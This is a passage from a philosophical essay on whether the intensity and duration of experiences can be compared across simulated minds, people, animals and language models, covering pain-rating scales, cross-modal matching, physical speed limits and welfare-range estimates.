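The waiting periods may also not be empty of experience. A processor holds its state between steps, much as a screen keeps showing a picture until the next one arrives. Mogensen suggests that consciousness might work the same way, so a pain could continue during the wait. But suppose an engineer pauses the simulation at a moment of agony and leaves the computer holding that state for a year. If holding the state is enough for pain, this would be a year of agony even though nothing in the computer was changing, which is very hard to believe. But if the pause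 adds no pain, it isn't clear why many short pauses would, and a slow simulation can consist mostly of short pauses.

A third commenter asked about frames that last no time, with gaps between them. Adding up their clock time would give zero, so a lifetime of agony would count for nothing. Counting frames seems more sensible in this case. Mogensen called this an interesting objection that he needed to think about more.

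### Schukraft's analogy with intensity

Schukraft defends the use of subjective duration by comparing it with intensity. One person may feel more pain than another from the same electric shock. We judge how bad the shock is for each person by how intense it feels, not by its voltage. He sees no reason to measure duration by clock time rather than by how long the experience feels.

Mogensen replies that the analogy instead supports distinguishing the duration of a pain from the duration of its stimulus, just as we distinguish the intensity of a pain from the intensity of its stimulus. If you touch a stove for a second and your hand hurts for an hour, the hour matters, but it can still be an hour of clock time. Caring about subjective duration instead would be like caring about how intense a pain seems rather than how intense it is, and it's doubtful that this distinction makes sense.

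This is a good reply because it shows that we can care about feelings and still measure how long they last with a clock, though it doesn't show that we should. The essay *The subject in subjective time* points out that Schukraft's analogy also ignores the idea that time matters because it tells us how much of an experience there is. If that idea is right, we need to know whether a fast mind has more experience per clock second than a slow one, and no comparison with electric shocks can settle this.

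### Whether speed could make a moment more intense

In human brains, stronger pains generally go with more activity. A simulation running 1,000 times faster has 1,000 times as many simulated impulses per clock second, so we might expect its pains to be stronger. If felt intensity were proportional to impulses per clock second, a pain of intensity 5 would become one of intensity 5,000.

But the simulated person would rate the pain the same as before. A faint itch would now be far more intense than the original person's worst agony, yet the simulated person would scratch it absent-mindedly. They couldn't notice the change by comparing the itch with earlier ones, because the speed doesn't alter what the simulation remembers.

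Most accounts of felt intensity imply that a pain is no more intense when the same mind runs faster, because it still represents the same amount of damage, outranks the same aims and takes up the same share of attention. Soland's account would imply a change only if the "amount" of attentional processing meant the amount per second of clock time. So speeding up a mind probably doesn't make its experiences more intense, though someone who thinks intensity depends on the physical rate of activity could accept the odd case of the itch.

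Changing how finely a mind divides up time changes what it experiences. Suppose a pain signal switches rapidly between 9 and 1. A mind that averages the signal over long frames would feel a steady 5. A mind with shorter frames would feel the 9s and the 1s separately, so its strongest moments would be more intense. Mogensen discusses this as a possible reason why faster minds might suffer more. Some philosophers think a pain's badness rises faster than its intensity. If badness is intensity squared, the alternating pain has an average badness of 41, compared with 25 for the steady one. Mogensen stresses that the averaging is a conjecture, and shorter frames would make no difference to a pain whose signal was already steady.

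Brains also add signals instead of averaging them. A dim flash lasting a tenth of a second is about as visible as a flash ten times as bright that lasts a hundredth, because the eye sums light over short periods. If pain worked like this, a slow mind might feel two quick jolts of 4 as one jolt of 8, while a fast mind would feel two separate jolts of 4. Finer timing would then make the strongest moments weaker. Neither averaging nor adding removes a limit on intensity. In the averaging case, the fast mind never feels more than the 9 already in the signal.

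Speed could also affect intensity indirectly. A person whose thoughts race during an injury might worry more about it and so feel it more strongly, or might find a distraction sooner. Mogensen says there is no good evidence on whether faster subjective time tends to bring stronger feelings.

An engineer could also use extra speed to build a larger mind. A processor 1,000 times faster than it needs to be can simulate 1,000 times as many nerve cells by switching between them, while the mind as a whole runs at human speed. If that mind felt more intensely, it would be because it had more cells.

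### How fast a mind could run

Physics limits how quickly anything can change. In 1998 the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system needs at least this much time to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it:

*h*/(4*E*)

Here *h* is Planck's constant and *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy. A system with one joule of energy, about enough to lift an apple one metre, can change state at most 6 × 10³³ times per second. If we count all the energy in a kilogram of matter, using *E* = *mc*², the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ changes per second.

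The mathematician Hans Bremermann had argued in the 1960s that no system can process more than *mc*²/*h* bits per second, which is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for a kilogram. This is a quarter of the Margolus–Levitin figure for the same mass, though his figure is in bits per second and theirs is in changes of state per second.

Neither limit is likely to matter in practice. If we divided one joule equally among 100 billion parts, roughly one for each nerve cell in a human brain, each part could change state 6 × 10²² times per second, while a nerve cell can fire about a thousand times per second.

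Signal delay sets a much lower limit for a mind the size of a brain. A signal travelling at 100 metres per second, the speed of our fastest nerve fibres, crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Light takes half a nanosecond. So a simulation spread over the same distances, and keeping the same relative timing, could run at most about three million times faster than a human brain. At that speed, each clock second would contain about five weeks of subjective time. If subjective duration counts, a steady pain of intensity 5 would amount to 15 million units of pain per clock second, but its intensity at each moment could still be 5. A smaller computer could run faster because its signals would travel shorter distances.

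The maximum processing rate under the Margolus–Levitin limit rises with a mind's energy, so the limit sets no single maximum for all possible minds. Even if felt intensity depended on processing rate, the limit alone would not set a uniform bound on intensity.

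## Comparing the strongest experiences of different people, species and machines

Claiming that a giant or very fast mind feels more intensely than we do means comparing experiences that nobody could have side by side. The same problem arises between two people. If both rate their pain 10 out of 10, one may still be in much more pain, either because they have different ideas of what a 10 is or because one is capable of worse pain.

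### What patients mean by a 10

To find out how patients understand the 0–10 scale, Griffin, Antoniak and colleagues (2020), in *Imagined Examples of Painful Experiences Provided by Chronic Low Back Pain Patients*, surveyed 149 people at a pain clinic in New York. Most had had back pain for over a year. They rated their current back pain, then listed up to five milder pains, five similar ones and five worse ones, and rated those too. The researchers analysed 797 of these examples. Four of the patients gave the following ratings:

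| Current back pain | Other pains that the same patient rated |
|---|---|
| 7 | Stubbed toe, 10 |
| 7 | Hour-old paper cut, 7 |
| 6 | Burn from a curling iron, 2 |
| 10 | Stubbed toe, 3; childbirth, 14 |

Patients rated a stubbed toe between 3 and 8, except for one who gave it a 10. Ratings of muscle cramps ran from 1 to 10. Patients agreed more about extreme pains, and almost everyone who mentioned childbirth gave it a 10. But 10 was the most common rating overall, and patients gave it to things as different as a bang on the shin, being burned alive and the loss of a dog.

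Griffin and colleagues think a pain rating of 10 often signals a failure of communication between patient and doctor. They suggest that a rating may reflect how far a pain threatens someone's plans, relationships and sense of self more than how intense it is. That explanation fits the lost dog better than the stubbed toe. The patient with the stubbed toe may have hit it unusually hard, or may have compared the pain only with that of other stubbed toes. This patient's pains may also cover a narrower range than other people's. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it shows that ratings are hard to compare, but not that people's strongest pains differ.

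Interviews with hospital patients support the idea that pain ratings combine several things. Bosdet, Herron and Williams (2021), in *Exploration of Hospital Inpatients' Use of the Verbal Rating Scale of Pain*, asked 45 patients in London how they chose between words such as "moderate" and "severe". Thirty-four judged a pain by how much it interfered with activities such as sleeping or conversation, and some chose a word partly to ask for painkillers. One patient counted duration as well as intensity. Comparing a broken leg with gastritis, this patient said that one had obviously hurt more, but that the other ultimately hurt more because it was there all the time. Another patient added up all their current pains.

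Griffin and colleagues suggest trying scales that use concrete examples instead of numbers. About 39% of their patients thought examples conveyed their pain better than the number did, and 19% thought they conveyed it worse. But two people who describe their pain "as bad as a broken arm" are in equal pain only if broken arms hurt them equally.

### Bartoshuk's matching method

The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk compared the strength of people's taste sensations using a standard unrelated to taste. She studied supertasters, who are born with more of the small structures on the tongue that hold taste buds. *Measuring Magnitude*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that supertasters and other people rated a cola about equally sweet on an ordinary scale, slightly above the middle. Bartoshuk then asked them to adjust a tone until it was as loud as the cola was sweet.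 The supertasters set it to 90 decibels and the others to 80. Because an increase of 10 decibels roughly doubles loudness, she concluded that the cola tasted twice as sweet to the supertasters.

This conclusion assumes that an 80-decibel tone sounds equally loud to both groups. *Differences in Our Sensory Worlds* (Bartoshuk, Fast and Snyder, 2005) allows the standard to vary from person to person, as long as it varies in the same way in each group. If it does, individual differences in hearing average out. The method is therefore better suited to comparing groups than to comparing two particular patients.

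Matching also can't detect when someone feels everything more strongly. Suppose supertasters experienced both the cola and the tone at twice the usual intensity. They would set the tone to 80 decibels, like everyone else, and the experiment would find no difference. Matching can only show that a person's sense of taste is strong compared with their hearing. The overall difference it misses is the kind that matters most when we compare different people's strongest experiences.

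People may not be matching felt strengths. *Sensory translation between audition and vision* discusses a theory that they instead match stimuli by their positions among others of the same kind. Someone might match a fairly sweet drink with a fairly loud tone, much as we might call both a child and a building tall. If supertasters had done only this, they should have chosen the same tone as everyone else, so the theory doesn't easily explain Bartoshuk's result. Such matching could still affect how large the difference appears.

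Another experiment tested whether sounds and lights share a single scale of felt strength. In *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions*, 13 people made two adjustments, one to double felt intensity and one to triple it. If there is a single scale, they should end at the same sound whether they use only sounds or use a light as the intermediate step. When they used a light, the final sound was about 3.6 decibels lower on average, or about 22% quieter if 10 decibels doubles loudness. This is evidence against a perfectly consistent common scale. It weakens Bartoshuk's comparison less, because an error that affects both groups equally would not change the difference between them.

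### The strongest imaginable sensation

Bartoshuk's general labelled magnitude scale uses its labels as the standard of comparison, so people don't have to listen to a tone. They mark a point on a line labelled only with words, and researchers convert the mark to a number. *The Relationships Between Common Measurements of Taste Function* gives the numbers as 6 for "weak", 17 for "moderate", 35 for "strong", 52 for "very strong" and 100 for "the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind". The words "of any kind" are meant to stop people from comparing a taste only with other tastes, or a pain only with other pains.

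The usual pain scale can even reverse a difference between two people. Suppose a woman's worst pain, during labour, reached 100 units and a man's worst pain reached 60. Each calls their own worst pain a 10. If they rate other pains in proportion, her 4 means 40 units and his 5 means 30, so he reports more pain than she does while feeling less. The new scale avoids this if both people imagine an equally strong sensation at the top of the scale.

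Bartoshuk's scale also leaves more room for patients with severe pain to report that it has got worse. APS's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* describes a study in which 80 pain-clinic patients averaged 6.13 out of 10 on an ordinary scale and 4.35 on Bartoshuk's. But the lower average doesn't show that they all had the same idea of the strongest imaginable sensation, which is the top of Bartoshuk's scale. Someone who has had cluster headaches can probably imagine a worse pain than someone who hasn't, and would then give the same burn a lower score.

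Ratings on the new scale still vary widely. In *One of the major challenges of masking the bitter taste in medications*, one group of tasters gave the same solution of quinine, a bitter substance, scores from 8.7 to 90. Some may have tasted far more bitterness than others, or they may have used the scale differently.

Researchers sometimes try to remove differences in how people use rating scales. In *A Comparison of Psychophysical Dose-Response Behaviour across 16 Sweeteners*, people rated the heaviness of bottles as well as the sweetness of drinks. Those who gave high ratings for one tended to give high ratings for the other (a correlation of 0.47). The researchers assumed that how strongly people taste sweetness is unrelated to how strongly they feel weight, so they attributed the correlation to rating habits. They lowered the sweetness scores of people who had rated the bottles as heavy.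 But the same correlation would appear if some people feel everything more intensely, and the correction would then erase a real difference.

A version of the scale for rating pleasure has a similar problem. According to *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale*, it allows valid comparisons of how much groups enjoy food only if their most extreme pleasures and displeasures are unrelated to food. If one group's greatest pleasure is eating, the top of its scale will rise with its enjoyment of food, so its ratings will understate that enjoyment.

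### Borg's assumption of equal ranges

The Swedish psychologist Gunnar Borg, who studied how hard exercise feels, dealt with the problem by assuming that "maximum effort" feels similar to most people, although some can do far more work than others before they reach it, as *Perceived Exertion* explains. Researchers had also found that felt exertion grows with workload according to a power law whose exponent, about 1.6 or 1.7, was similar from person to person.

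These assumptions make comparison easy. Suppose one cyclist can manage at most 200 watts and another 400 watts, and both are pedalling at 100 watts. The first is working at half her maximum and the second at a quarter of his. With an exponent of 1.6, her perceived exertion is about 33% of the shared maximum and his is about 11%, so the ride feels about three times as hard to her as to him.

Borg's method may work well for exercise, where a coach mainly needs to know how close someone is to exhaustion. It cannot be used to test whether people's maximums differ, because it assumes that they don't. If one cyclist's strongest feeling of exertion were five times as intense as another's, a ride that brought both equally close to exhaustion would feel harder to the first, but their power output and ratings might not show it. The method also needs a recognisable end point. Cyclists can pedal until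 they are exhausted, but researchers could not ethically take volunteers to the limit of pain.

Bartoshuk and Borg can both be right about whether people have equal ranges, because Bartoshuk's example of childbirth concerns the worst pain someone has felt, while Borg's assumption, extended to pain, concerns the worst pain someone could feel. A man who has never had anything worse than a broken wrist might be capable of pain as intense as any woman has felt in labour.

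### Trading intensity for duration

The trade-offs a person would accept between hours of different pains could put those pains on a ratio scale, but they do not let us compare two people's pains. Suppose Anna would accept up to 10 hours of a mild headache to avoid one hour of migraine, and Ben would accept up to 100. Even if this means that Anna's migraine is 10 times as bad as her headache and Ben's migraine is 100 times as bad as his headache, Ben's migraine may be no worse than Anna's, because his headache may be only a tenth as bad as hers. We could use these ratios to compare their migraines only if we already knew how their headaches compared.

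Their choices may also reflect something other than how the pains feel. Ben may be unusually frightened of migraines, or have more free time to put up with a headache. Griffin and colleagues note that people's memories of labour and surgery probably depend on the most painful moments. If people pay too little attention to how long a remembered pain lasted, 100 hours of headache will seem hardly worse than 10. They will then accept too many hours of headache, which will make the migraine look worse than it was.

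### Brain activity as a measure of pain

A brain recording does not depend on how anyone uses words or numbers. The most promising measure is gamma activity, a rhythm of 30 to 150 cycles per second that electrodes on the scalp can detect. According to Rethink Priorities, gamma activity correlates with how much pain people report and with signs of pain in mice and rats.

To use gamma activity as a measure of pain, we need to know how much pain a given amount of activity indicates, and at present we can learn this only by asking people. Suppose the same burn produces twice as much gamma activity in Anna as in Ben, and she rates it 8 while he rates it 4. This is some evidence that she feels more pain, since a habit of giving high ratings should not affect the recording. It does not show that her pain is twice as strong, because gamma activity and ratings might both grow faster or slower than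 pain does.

If both had rated the burn 4, we couldn't tell from the recording alone who was in more pain. Anna might underrate her pain, or her skull might be thinner and let more of the signal through. The most intense pains are especially hard to measure this way, because people in agony tense their faces, and face and scalp muscles produce signals in the same frequency range.

Doctors have also tried combining heart rate, sweating, pupil size and other bodily signs into a single score. A 2015 review by Ruth Cowen and colleagues found that such combinations predict pain better than any one sign, but not reliably enough for general use as an objective measure.

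### Why cleverer animals might feel more or less

Other animals can't rate their experiences, so researchers lose their main way of calibrating brain recordings. They have scales for judging pain from the faces of rats, rabbits and horses, but no way to convert a score on one scale into a score on another. This is one reason Schukraft, in his report for Rethink Priorities, found no good measure of intensity across species. The same behaviour can also mean different things. Mice urinate in a new place to mark it with their scent, while rats do so out of fear. Prey animals show little sign of injury, perhaps because they feel less pain or because predators choose victims that look hurt.

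Schukraft thinks it is too simple to expect more intelligent animals to have more intense feelings, as some people do, because intelligence consists of many abilities, and most of them could make feelings either more or less intense.

| Ability | How it might make pain milder | How it might make pain stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering and anticipating | A patient knows that the pain will end | A patient dreads the next migraine |
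| Reasoning about causes | A vaccination hurts less if we know its purpose | An injury hurts more if we think it unjust |
| Controlling attention | We can think about something else | We can dwell on the pain |
| Self-awareness | We can look beyond the present moment | We can fear our own death |

The philosopher Sahar Akhtar suggests that animals with only a basic sense of time may be worst off, because they can dread a pain but can't take comfort in its ending. There is also modest evidence that people who are better at ignoring irrelevant information tend to be less sensitive to pain in experiments.

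Emotional complexity points more clearly towards a wider range. In one study that Schukraft cites, people with severe depression lost about 80% of their wellbeing, nearly twice as much as people in extreme pain or discomfort. An animal that can't become depressed or lonely may therefore miss some of the worst experiences a human can have. But these figures measure wellbeing over a period, and depression may reduce it more than severe pain does because it lasts all day, even if no single moment is worse.

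Most of these abilities seem more likely to affect everyday pains than the most intense ones. A dog may find a vaccination worse than we do because nobody can explain it to the dog, but an explanation does little to ease the pain of a kidney stone. Schukraft notes that some physical pains may be so intense that they crowd out every other feeling. Such pains may leave no room for dread or consolation, and a clever animal's pain might then be much the same as a simpler one's.

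Schukraft thinks we have more reason to expect other mammals to have a range of intensity roughly like ours than a much wider one. Largely the same parts of the brain seem to produce emotion in all mammals, and the chemistry is similar. This is a sensible starting point, but shared anatomy is weak evidence of equal strength, since mouse and human hearts have the same basic structure and ours pump thousands of times as much blood with each beat.

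### Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities later tried to put numbers on these differences, in a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. The researchers defined an animal's welfare range as the difference between the best and the worst its life can be at a moment, and set the human range at 1. They looked for evidence of dozens of traits, such as anxiety-like behaviour and various kinds of learning, in eleven kinds of farmed animal. They used several models to estimate welfare ranges from this evidence, combined the results, and reduced them to allow for the chance that an animal feels nothing.

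The middle estimate for chickens, published in 2023, was about a third of the human range. The 90% interval ran from about 0.002 to almost 0.9 of the human range, so we can conclude little more than that chickens probably have a narrower range than we do.

Estimates of an animal's welfare range depend heavily on the model. If the range grows in proportion to the number of nerve cells, a chicken, with about 220 million, has about 0.003 of the range of a human, with about 86 billion. If all animals that feel anything have equal ranges, the chicken's figure is 1, nearly 400 times as large. In another of the project's models, complex thought dilutes feeling, which raises the estimates for simpler animals. Combining the models gives a single figure, but it depends on the weight given to each model, and no experiment has shown which model is right.

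The results use the human range as the unit, so they also don't show how wide any range is. If a chicken's range is a third of a human's, how much intensity that covers depends on whether the strongest human pain is a hundred or a million times as intense as the mildest. People's ranges may also differ, in which case the unit depends on which human is used.

The width of a range also does not tell us how bad the worst experience is. Suppose that human experience runs from −50 to +50. The experience of an animal with half that range could run from −25 to +25, or from −50 to 0. In the second case, its worst pain would be as bad as ours, although it could feel no pleasure. The project avoids this problem by assuming that an animal's best and worst experiences are equally far from neutral, which may well be false.

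### Ratings from artificial systems

A language model can also give a number between 0 and 10, but its ratings cannot anchor a scale. It has learned from human writing that people call agony a 10, so it could give that answer whether it felt agony, faint unease or nothing, and its developers can train it to answer differently. It also lacks the brain regions and chemistry that support comparisons between mammals. Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung tried to measure the welfare of language models in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025). The models' stated preferences among topics agreed fairly well with the topics they chose while moving through a virtual environment. But small changes to the prompts altered the models' answers to a wellbeing questionnaire, and Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether they measured welfare at all. Even perfectly consistent answers would show only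 which things a model prefers, not how its strongest feeling, if it has any, compares with a toothache.

### Whether there is a fact to discover

Perhaps these methods fail because there is nothing for them to measure. Knutsson doubts that pleasure and pain have enough quantitative structure to be added up. Even if he is right, one person's pain could still be worse than another's, since ranking requires less structure than adding. A more thorough sceptic denies that we can even rank the experiences of different minds. The economist William Stanley Jevons came close to this view in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), arguing that no mind can see into another and that feelings seem to have no common denominator.

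In their best argument, sceptics imagine a person who feels everything twice as strongly as everyone else but makes the same choices, matches the same tones to the same drinks and gives the same ratings. They conclude that if nothing this person says or does could ever reveal the difference, it does not exist.

One reply to the sceptic is that some comparisons between minds are hard to deny. Suppose scientists made an exact copy of Anna while she had a severe migraine. If feelings depend on what happens in the brain, Anna and her copy would be in equally intense pain. If the scientists then gave the copy a painkiller and its migraine faded, Anna's pain would be stronger than her copy's, although nobody would have felt both. To deny this, the sceptic has to say that there is no fact about whether two identical brains feel the same, which is much less plausible than saying that strangers' pains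 are hard to compare.

The reply also explains how someone could feel everything twice as strongly. If feelings depend on the brain, something in that person's brain must differ from ours. The difference might not show in their behaviour, but a scientist who knew how brains produce intensity could find it.

It is less clear how far such comparisons extend. We could imagine changing Anna's copy one nerve cell at a time until it was just like Ben, and it would be strange if comparisons with Anna suddenly became meaningless along the way. But they might become vague, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Human brains are similar enough that there is probably a fact about whether Anna or Ben can feel the worse pain, and the same may be true of humans and pigs. Shrimp and computers, if they have feelings at all, may produce them quite differently from us, so there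 may be no definite answer about how their strongest feelings compare with ours. In that case, each of these minds could still have its own maximum, but there would be no fact about whether a single limit applies to all of them.
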